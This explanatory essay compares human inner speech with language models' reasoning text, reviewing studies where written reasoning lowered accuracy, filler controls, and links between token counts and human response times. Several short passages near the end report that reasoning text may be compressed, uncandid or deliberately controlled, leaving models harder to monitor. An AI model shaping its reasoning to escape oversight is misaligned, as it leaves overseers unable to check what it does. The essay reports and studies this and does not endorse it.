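The rules form a finite-state grammar, which is a network of points with arrows between them. Each arrow carries a letter, and any route from start to finish spells a valid string. Liu and colleagues generated 100 such grammars. For each one, they showed a model 15 valid strings and asked whether each of 44 new strings was valid. Half of the new strings were valid, and they made the other half invalid by changing one letter. This gave 4,400 problems, and guessing would get half of them right.

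One grammar produced 15 examples, including FDMQUQC, FDQMUMR, FDQXDC and DGBDC. The new string, DGBDQC, was also valid. When GPT-4o reasoned in writing, it rejected the string for having six letters and wrote that all the examples had seven, although several had five or six. Checking pairs of neighbouring letters would have worked better, since every pair in DGBDQC also occurs in the four examples shown here.

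| Model | Direct answer (%) | With reasoning text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5 | 64.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7 | 62.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0 | 62.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9 | 57.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9 | 67.7 |

Scores fell by about two points for each of three other Llama models but did not fall for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the harm was not universal even among models of the same period.

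The largest drop that Liu and colleagues report, 36.3 points, compares two different models. On 440 problems from ten of the grammars, GPT-4o got 94.0% right with direct answers, while OpenAI's o1-preview, which always reasons before it answers, got 57.7%. The models also differ in their training, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap. In a fairer comparison on the same problems, GPT-4o alone fell from 94.0% to 62.5% when it wrote out its reasoning, a drop of 31.5 points.

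### Faces and vehicles

In the face task, models saw a face and had to pick the same person from five candidates. Liu and colleagues made 500 such problems with an image generator. The five candidates in each problem matched on seven features, including age group, eye colour and hair length, so an ordinary description could not distinguish them.

All six models scored lower with reasoning text. GPT-4o fell from 64.0% to 51.2% and Claude 3 Opus from 44.0% to 29.6%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell only from 97.8% to 94.8%. The small losses of the two weakest models are weak evidence about the effect of reasoning text. With and without it, both scored below the 20% expected from guessing, often because they answered that all the pictures showed the same person.

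For the third task, Liu and colleagues adapted the vehicle experiment in which explaining had made people overlook exceptions. A model sorted ten vehicles into two classes, was told the right answer after each guess, and repeated the list until it made no mistakes or had completed 15 rounds. A feature related to climate predicted the class about 80% of the time, and each vehicle had a unique licence plate. Across 240 lists, GPT-4o averaged 2.9 rounds with direct answers and 12.5 with reasoning text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 2.3 rounds to 6.4, and Claude 3 Opus from 2.4 to 5.5.

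With reasoning text, GPT-4o levelled off at about eight vehicles out of ten classified correctly, the score it would get by following the climate pattern and ignoring the exceptions. Forgetting can't explain this, because the earlier vehicles and their correct classes were still in its input, and the model had only to find the same licence plate there. When Liu and colleagues told it to match licence plates and ignore the other features, it learned every list in two rounds, with or without reasoning text.

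### Where the human pattern did not carry over

The other three tasks gave mixed results or none:

- **Contradictions.** People become worse at noticing that two statements conflict if they first have to explain how both could be true. Reasoning text raised GPT-4o's accuracy on one set of such problems from 53% to 94%, though Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus lost four or five points. Liu and colleagues point out that the people in the original experiment had no training in logic, whereas models have read a great deal of it.
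- **Tilting cups.** People judge better how far a cup of water can tilt if they imagine the movement instead of reasoning in words. Reasoning text made no reliable difference to any of the five models tested. Liu and colleagues suggest that models lack the experience of movement that helps people.
- **Choosing an apartment.** People who briefly saw 48 statements about four apartments chose worse after deliberating than after a distracting task. Most models chose better with reasoning text. When one apartment was clearly the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 81% to 95%. The explanation here is that models can consult every statement again, while people have to rely on memory.

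These explanations are plausible, but Liu and colleagues did not test them separately. They acknowledge that adapting the tasks may have removed whatever causes the harm in people. For instance, a model that could keep only brief notes on each apartment might also choose worse after deliberating.

### How far the parallel goes

To check whether human failures are a useful guide, Liu and colleagues compared their 50 results with 378 published comparisons between direct answers and reasoning text. They drew 50 of the published results at random, 100,000 times, and none of these samples had as large an average loss as theirs, so the six tasks were clearly unusual. But the 50 results are not independent, because models given the same problems tend to fail together. The method found consistent harm in three of the six kinds of task, which is too small a sample to show how well it would work on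 others.

People and models may also fail for different reasons. The human face experiments test memory for a face that people can no longer see. The models still had the original picture in their input, so their writing could not damage a memory of it.

At least three explanations are possible for the models' losses. Words may be badly suited to the material, as with faces. The reasoning text may push the examples further from the answer, which makes them harder to use. Or the model may write a wrong rule or a false statement and then follow it. The table shows what each explanation predicts for three changes an experimenter could make.

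| Explanation | Filler of the same length | Reasoning text moved before the examples | Right rule or statement supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words fit badly | No harm | Harm remains | Little help, if words can't capture what matters |
| Examples too far away | As much harm as reasoning text | Harm disappears | Harm remains |
| Wrong rule | No harm | Harm remains | Harm disappears |

The vehicle task gives the wrong-rule explanation some support, because GPT-4o levelled off at the score that the climate pattern would give. But reasoning text still did harm when Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o which feature to use. When they told it only to focus on the licence plate, it learned the list in all 30 trials with direct answers but in 11 of 30 with reasoning text. The harm disappeared completely only when they also told it to check for earlier vehicles with the same plate. The grammar task is even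 less clear, because telling GPT-4o to look at pairs of letters raised its accuracy with reasoning text only to 68.4%. It may therefore also have carried out the right method badly.

Liu and colleagues also tested an easier version of the face task, with 100 problems in which the five faces had different descriptions, so that words could help to tell them apart. If reasoning in words does harm because words describe faces badly, the harm should have been smaller on this version. GPT-4o's accuracy instead fell from 61% to 32%, a larger loss than on the harder version, which counts against that explanation.

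### Reciting a sonnet before answering

A filler control can separate harm caused by what the text says from harm caused by its length. If $D$ is accuracy with direct answers, $F$ with filler of the same length and $C$ with reasoning text, then

$$C - D = (F - D) + (C - F).$$

The first bracket is the effect of adding any text, and the second is the effect of the reasoning text's content. If filler leaves accuracy unchanged and reasoning text lowers it, the content causes the harm. That result would fit the content account, on which misleading words should lower performance, but it would not show whether language was unsuitable or the model had written something false. Filler can also help a model, which might hide some harm from distance.

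Unlike Liu and colleagues, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) included a filler condition in *The Curse of CoT*. They tested 16 models on nine sets of problems that require learning a pattern from examples. In one problem, the list 43, 47, 41, 83, 0, 22 becomes 22, because the rule is to keep everything after the first zero. Direct answers were on average 5.1 percentage points more accurate than answers given after reasoning text.

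In a further test, six of the models recited Shakespeare's sonnets or counted down before answering problems from three sets. Accuracy generally fell as this irrelevant text got longer, as it should if distance from the examples matters. But on two of the three sets, the irrelevant text did less harm than real reasoning, even when it was longer, so distance can't explain all of the harm from reasoning.

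Zheng and colleagues also removed the conclusion from each reasoning text and moved the text in front of the examples. Accuracy rose substantially but stayed below that of direct answers, which again suggests that both distance and content matter. Neither test isolates distance perfectly, because reciting a sonnet is itself a task, and a wrong rule may influence a model less when it comes before the examples than when the model has just written it.

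The models were better at applying a rule they had been given than at finding it themselves, which supports the wrong-rule explanation. But they did not always follow the rules they wrote. For the list 18, 91, 89, 21, 0, 53, 40, 93, Llama 3.1 405B wrote a rule about numbers smaller than the one before them. Its rule would have given 89, 21, 53, 40, but the model answered 53, 40, 93, which was correct. It had apparently picked up the pattern from the examples but failed to describe it.

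### A false sentence about a picture

*Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (Zhang, 2026) gives the clearest comparison of reasoning text with filler. Eight open models answered questions about pictures, such as whether one shape is in front of another. Reasoning text reliably lowered accuracy in six of them, by 1.4 to 9.2 points. With neutral prose of the same length, all eight stayed within 2.3 points of their direct-answer accuracy. Showing the picture again after the reasoning text recovered less than a point, so the drop was not simply due to losing track of the picture.

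How Zhang inserted the filler greatly affected accuracy. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 85.9% right with direct answers and 82.1% with reasoning text. With filler in the same reply as the answer, it got only 76.6%, because the filler changed which option letter it tended to choose. With filler in a separate reply, it got 86.6%. The reasoning text would look helpful compared with the same-reply filler, but the separate-reply filler shows that it was harmful. Putting the reasoning text in a separate reply made no difference.

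Zhang then edited the text's first sentence about which shape was in front, replacing the model's claim with the true one, and let the model continue writing. Five of the six models tested then scored 14 to 35 points higher than when they answered directly. Replacing the claim with a neutral sentence did not help, because the models went on to make new mistakes.

In three models, a probe could usually recover the true order of the shapes from the model's internal activations at the point where the model wrote a false statement, so the models had not failed to detect the order. Language could also express the answer easily, as in "The circle is in front of the square."

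Models relied more on statements they had already written than on the picture. Zhang mirrored 151 photographs, which swapped left and right. When seven models answered directly, mirroring shifted their answers by an average of 70 points, where 100 would mean that they always followed the picture. When Zhang kept the reasoning text that each model had written for the original photograph, without its conclusion, the shift was only 3 points. This resembles one explanation of verbal overshadowing in people, in which a description competes with a visual memory, except that the models still had the picture.

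The harm from writing depended on the questions. On 767 questions about ordinary photographs, the seven models' overall scores changed by between −3.1 and +1.3 points, and none of these changes was reliable. Writing also weakened some models' tendency to pick the lower object as the closer one, which improved their answers when the lower object was not closer.

### Newer models

Most later studies used different tasks from Liu and colleagues, and some again compare different models. Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, asked eight models to infer unusual rules from records of chess, card and dice games. On one hidden chess rule, non-reasoning models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 55% to 65%, while their reasoning counterparts scored below 25%. But two of the four reasoning models had only 32 billion parameters, compared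 with DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion. About half of the reasoning models' failures in chess involved arithmetic on things that weren't numbers, which fits the wrong-rule explanation.

Zheng and colleagues also compared a more closely matched pair, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built from the same base. Across three sets of problems, V3 averaged 26.5% with direct answers and R1 averaged 26.8%. Reasoning text did not lower the average score, but R1 used about 13 times as many tokens, with input tokens given less weight.

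Researchers can switch reasoning on and off in some newer models, so they can test its effect without comparing two different models. *SyntaxBench* (2026) did this with tasks such as recognising palindromes. Reasoning made Qwen3.6-27B less accurate when it was given one example, but made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B on four tasks it already did nearly perfectly. The paper attributes the harm to variation in output format, so Qwen may have presented its answers badly without reasoning any worse.

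Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, tested a prediction based on the grammar results. If reasoning disrupts learned statistical associations in general, it should also weaken stereotypes, such as pairing men's names with careers. On a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1 (maximum bias), reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.1's average score from 0.59 to 0.18. OpenAI's o3 also scored well below GPT-4.1, but reasoning hardly changed the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3. Reasoning did not similarly reduce associations unrelated to social groups, such as the negative tone of the word "cause". It therefore seems unlikely that reasoning disrupts statistical associations in general. Training against social bias may explain the difference between the two kinds of association.

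Zhang's study also tested six commercial models from 2026 on a difficult set of overlapping shapes. Visible reasoning text did not reliably lower any model's score. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 85.2% without it and 84.7% with it. However, most of these models also used hidden reasoning before giving their "direct" answers, so the comparison can't show how they would score without any reasoning.

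When Zhang changed the picture but kept the models' earlier text, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon followed the new picture. Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and HY4 mostly followed the old text, as the open models had. Zhang had turned reasoning off for these last three, so the first three may have done better because they could reason again before answering. But GPT-6 Astra also followed the new picture in all 59 pairs of easier questions that it answered without hidden reasoning.

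## Differences between inner speech and reasoning tokens

In Liu and colleagues' apartment task, models could reread every statement, while people had to rely on memory. This is one of several differences between inner speech and reasoning tokens, and each weakens a different inference from people to models.

### Speech in note form

The psychologist Lev Vygotsky argued in 1934 that inner speech differs from ordinary speech in grammar and meaning, not just in being silent. People leave out the topic of a sentence because they already know what they are thinking about, so their inner speech resembles notes. A word can also mean more in inner speech than in speech to others. In an example from Alderson-Day and Fernyhough, someone who silently says "interview" may have in mind an appointment, worry, hopes for the future and the need to prepare.

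Fernyhough distinguishes condensed inner speech from expanded inner speech, which keeps much of the sound and turn-taking of a conversation. He proposes that people use the condensed form by default and expand it under stress or when a task is hard.

Even if people can think with fragments such as "interview", models could lose information by shortening their reasoning text to similar fragments. A person's fragment works partly as a reminder of things they remember anyway, such as which interview it is and how the last one went. A model can supply the usual associations of "interview" from its training, but anything it has concluded about this particular interview has to be in the text, or the model has to work it out again.

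The difference in form may be shrinking. *GPT-6 Astra全面解析* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning text is markedly compressed and that people find it harder to supervise the model by reading it. Tests on models are needed to find out whether such compression reduces accuracy, since people's success with fragmentary inner speech can't settle the question.

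Some thoughts seem to have no words. In studies using descriptive experience sampling, a method associated with the psychologist Russell Hurlburt, people reported definite thoughts without words or images about 22% of the time. Participants make brief notes at each signal and later describe the moment in a detailed interview, and they get better at this with training. The results sometimes appear to contradict what people say about their inner speech in questionnaires, which ask for a general judgement instead of a report on one moment. Critics say the long interviews may shape the experiences people report. The 22% figure is therefore uncertain, but it would be unwise to assume that a person without words in mind has stopped thinking.

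A lack of reasoning text is also poor evidence that a model did not reason. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Still, people's ability to think without words is a poor reason to expect that models can do without text. A person can think without words for a whole minute, with each moment building on the last, but a model that writes nothing before its answer has only one pass through its layers to find it.

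### A word that fades and a token that stays

People soon forget many of the words they say to themselves, whereas a token stays in the model's input as long as the whole text fits in the context window. GPT-6 Astra's context window holds about 1.05 million tokens.

Explanations of human memory that depend on forgetting don't apply to reasoning tokens. People recall fewer long words than short ones and mix up words that sound alike, but a model has no fading sounds to refresh or confuse. If a model writes "so we have 144" three times, it can't be rehearsing the number as a person would. The repetition might still help by putting the number closer to where the model needs it, since distance seemed to matter in Zheng and colleagues' experiments.

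Mistakes in a model's reasoning tokens also stay in its input, along with the question, and every later pass can use them. A person who silently says "154" instead of "144" may forget the wrong number within a few seconds and have to do the sum again.

### What happens between words

After saying "one forty four" to themselves, a person might picture the sum, feel unsure about it and remember a similar mistake from school before the next word. The brain carries these changes forward whether or not they enter inner speech, so even a perfect recording of that speech would miss much of what determines the person's next thought.

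For an ordinary language model, the text misses nothing of this kind. Suppose that someone saves a question and a half-finished reasoning text, switches off the computer, and a week later gives the text to another copy of the same model. The second copy can carry on exactly where the first stopped. Its internal numbers, or activations, are

$$A_k = f_\theta(S_k),$$

where $S_k$ is the sequence of tokens so far, $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and $f$ is the calculation that its layers perform. The same tokens always give the same activations, even if a person typed them. To get the same next word as well, the second copy may need the same random numbers, because models often choose among likely tokens at random.

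So the tokens are a complete record of where the calculation stands. The record still isn't readable, because $A_k$ depends on $\theta$ as well as on $S_k$, and a reader doesn't know what the parameters will do with the tokens. Similarly, a chess position contains what a chess program needs to choose a move, but nobody can tell from the board alone which move the program will choose. Levy and colleagues suggest that even a sentence such as "I need to reconsider this approach" might encode something other than second thoughts. They also cite a 2025 experiment in which readers could not identify the causal relations behind a reasoning text.

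When people repeat "the" to suppress inner speech and still solve a visual puzzle, they keep their mental pictures, their other memories and whatever they have worked out so far. Deleting a model's reasoning text removes every intermediate result except those the model can work out again in one forward pass. So the small effect of suppression on people's visual reasoning is no reason to expect a small effect when a model loses its text.

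### At most 17 bits per token

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 100,000, one token can convey at most

$$\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6 \text{ bits}.$$

A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys about 16.6 bits only if all 100,000 tokens were equally likely. In general, a token that had probability $p$ conveys $-\log_2 p$ bits. A "144" that was 50% likely conveys one bit, and one that was 90% likely conveys about 0.15 bits.

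The list of numbers behind the token is much larger. In Claude 3 Sonnet it has over 10,000 numbers. If the software uses 16 bits for each, the list takes up more than 160,000 bits, nearly 10,000 times the maximum for a token. A reasoning text of 1,000 tokens could convey at most about 16,600 bits, roughly a tenth of the space that one list takes up. The real gap is probably smaller, because these figures compare a maximum amount of information with an amount of storage, and many of the numbers may be redundant.

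A text can be a complete record of the state and still convey very little, because information can determine a result without making it available. The question "What is 24 × 36?" determines the answer, 864, but a person reading it still has to do the multiplication. Similarly, the tokens determine all the activations, but the layers still have to calculate them.

The 17-bit limit therefore applies to the results that can return to the first layer at each step. The other results stay in the vectors stored for each token, and later tokens can use them only in higher layers.

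People also convey little information per word, at most about 15 bits when choosing among 30,000 words. But a person who says "interview" still has the worry and the plan in mind, and the next thought can start from those. Writing down a word for a thought does not necessarily keep the whole thought available to a model for further work. Even a long, careful-looking text may represent only a small part of what the model's layers calculated.

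### From conversation to self-control, and from text to rewards

In Vygotsky's theory, children learn to talk to themselves by first talking with other people. A parent helps a child with a task by talking it through. Later the child talks aloud while doing the task alone, which psychologists call private speech, and eventually the child talks silently. Vygotsky thought that speech changes profoundly during this process and that children come to use it to direct their own behaviour. John B. Watson, the founder of behaviourism, had thought that speech simply gets quieter until it becomes a whisper and then silent thought.

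Most studies suggest that nearly all children use private speech, and research has largely supported Vygotsky's claims about how it relates to task difficulty and performance. A common objection to his theory is that children can hold speech sounds in memory before private speech appears, possibly as early as 18 months. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough answer that the theory is about how children come to use language to control themselves, not when they acquire the memory that makes this possible.

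Unlike a person, a model starts by learning to predict text, most of which people wrote for other people to read. Developers then reward it for correct answers, as MIT News' *The cost of thinking* describes, so that it more often produces the kinds of steps that lead to them. If the rewards depend only on the answer, this second stage doesn't require the steps to mean what they appear to mean.

When a child says "wait, not that one" and puts down a puzzle piece, saying the words may have made the child stop. A model that writes "wait" learned the word from texts in which people used it that way, and later rewards may have made it more or less frequent. The word could serve the same purpose in the model, a different one, or none. Boppana and colleagues found that such remarks don't reliably coincide with a change in the model's predicted answer, so there is reason to check each case.

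Children talk aloud before they talk silently, but models don't need to write out reasoning about a kind of problem before they get better at answering it without reasoning text. Researchers have imitated the human order by training a model on written steps and then gradually removing them. However, Pachocki and colleagues found that better prediction of ordinary text also improves the answers models give without reasoning text.

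### Changing a word halfway through

An experimenter can change a number in a model's half-finished reasoning text and let the model continue, as Lanham and colleagues did, but nobody can do that to a person's inner speech. The nearest equivalent is an experiment in which Risko and colleagues secretly added a word to students' computer files, which are external records rather than inner speech.

Articulatory suppression, in which a person repeats a word aloud to disrupt inner speech, is much less precise than editing a model's reasoning tokens. If editing one number changes a model's answer while suppression hardly affects a person's, the difference may come from the methods, so the comparison can't show that words matter less to people than to models.

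Unlike inner speech, which only the speaker hears, a model's reasoning text can have readers. Developers can monitor it, and users can give instructions about it. Pachocki and colleagues found that reinforcement learning (training with rewards) and training on model-written text can each increase a model's ability to control what its reasoning text contains. People may deceive themselves, but they have no listener to hide their inner speech from. A model's reasoning text may not be candid, even if it looks like private talk.

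### Hard for people, long for models

Despite these differences, models tend to write more on problems that take people longer. De Varda and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, compared the length of models' reasoning text with people's response times. The published version covers seven types of problem, from arithmetic to puzzles that involve inferring how one coloured grid turns into another. Arithmetic took people the least time and the models the fewest tokens, and the grid puzzles took the most of both.

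Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, report the correlations for DeepSeek-R1, where 1 would mean a perfect positive linear relation and 0 would mean no linear relation. The correlation was 0.97 across the averages for the seven types of problem, but averaged 0.57 among problems of the same type. The second figure is more informative because it is based on many problems of each type, while seven averages can correlate strongly for many reasons, such as some types of problem having longer questions.

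Question length can also mislead within a type. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), people and models had to find the best explanation for something, and item length correlated at 0.67 with how long people took. GPT-OSS-120B's token counts still matched people's times after the researchers controlled for length.

Hu and Wang found a more detailed match between people and models in arithmetic. People took longer over sums with a carry, such as 58 + 67, when the sums were in digits, but not reliably longer when they were in words. GPT-OSS-120B likewise used reliably more tokens for carries only when the sums were in digits. A general habit of writing a lot would not produce that pattern. They also found that the match with people stayed the same at low, medium and high reasoning effort, but this result is less impressive because the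 setting hardly changed how much the models wrote.

### A thousand tokens for a simple sentence

A correlation can be high even if a model writes far too much. Hu and Wang correlated the logarithms of times and token counts. If a model used ten times as many tokens, $T$, for every problem, then

$$\log(10T) = \log 10 + \log T,$$

which shifts every point by the same amount and leaves the correlation unchanged.

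In separate experiments, researchers gave DeepSeek-R1 sentences that people find hard to read, such as "More girls graduated from high school last year than John did", which sounds fine at first but makes no sense. The control sentence replaced "John" with "boys". For both, the model had to say who graduated. It wrote over 1,000 more tokens on average for the hard sentences than for the controls, as the comparison with people would predict. But it also wrote about 1,000 tokens for many of the control sentences, and about 3,000 for another cluster. The model often returned to the same points and repeated whole phrases.

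The same researchers tested 114 pairs that included sentences such as "While the secretary typed the memo neared completion", in which readers first take the memo to be what the secretary typed. DeepSeek-R1 usually wrote 200 to 300 more tokens for these than for simpler versions. It also wrote more for questions that people more often got wrong, even among the simple versions. Yet for some simple sentences it discussed at length whether a verb had an object, which an English speaker can judge without thinking about grammar. The length of the model's text is therefore a much better guide to which sentences people find harder than to how much thought people need to understand them.

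Models and people also differ in how long they persist on problems they fail to solve. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed de Varda and colleagues' data. On the grid puzzles, the length of a model's reasoning text correlated with the time people took at only 0.16 to 0.30, depending on the model. People who solved a given puzzle had spent about 27% longer on it than people who failed. Some of those who failed had given up early. In the fastest quarter of failed attempts, people typically made 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter. Models wrote longer texts when they failed than when they succeeded, even on the same puzzle.

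Each model tried each puzzle only once, so Wang had to compare attempts by different models and couldn't show that one model writes more when it is going to fail. The pattern was also less clear for a third kind of problem, about relations between things. At least for the grid puzzles, though, longer human attempts were more likely to succeed, while model attempts with longer reasoning text were more likely to fail. A correlation across puzzles can't show this difference because it uses only how long each puzzle takes.

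The match in difficulty also depends on how developers train a model. Hu and Wang cite earlier work on smaller models trained to imitate the reasoning texts of larger ones. The smaller models still wrote long texts, but the average correlation between text length and the time people took was 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the larger models. A text can therefore look carefully reasoned even when its length is a worse guide to difficulty.

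Response time includes everything a person does before answering, some of which may not involve words, such as rotating a shape in their mind. De Varda told MIT News that the models produce tokens "as if they were talking to themselves", but that their calculations probably take place in some non-linguistic form, as he thinks human thought does. Part of his reason was that a model's text can contain mistakes or nonsense even when the answer is right. The match between token counts and response times is good evidence that people and models find many of the same problems hard. To find out whether inner speech resembles reasoning text, researchers would also have to measure how much of the response time people spend talking to themselves.
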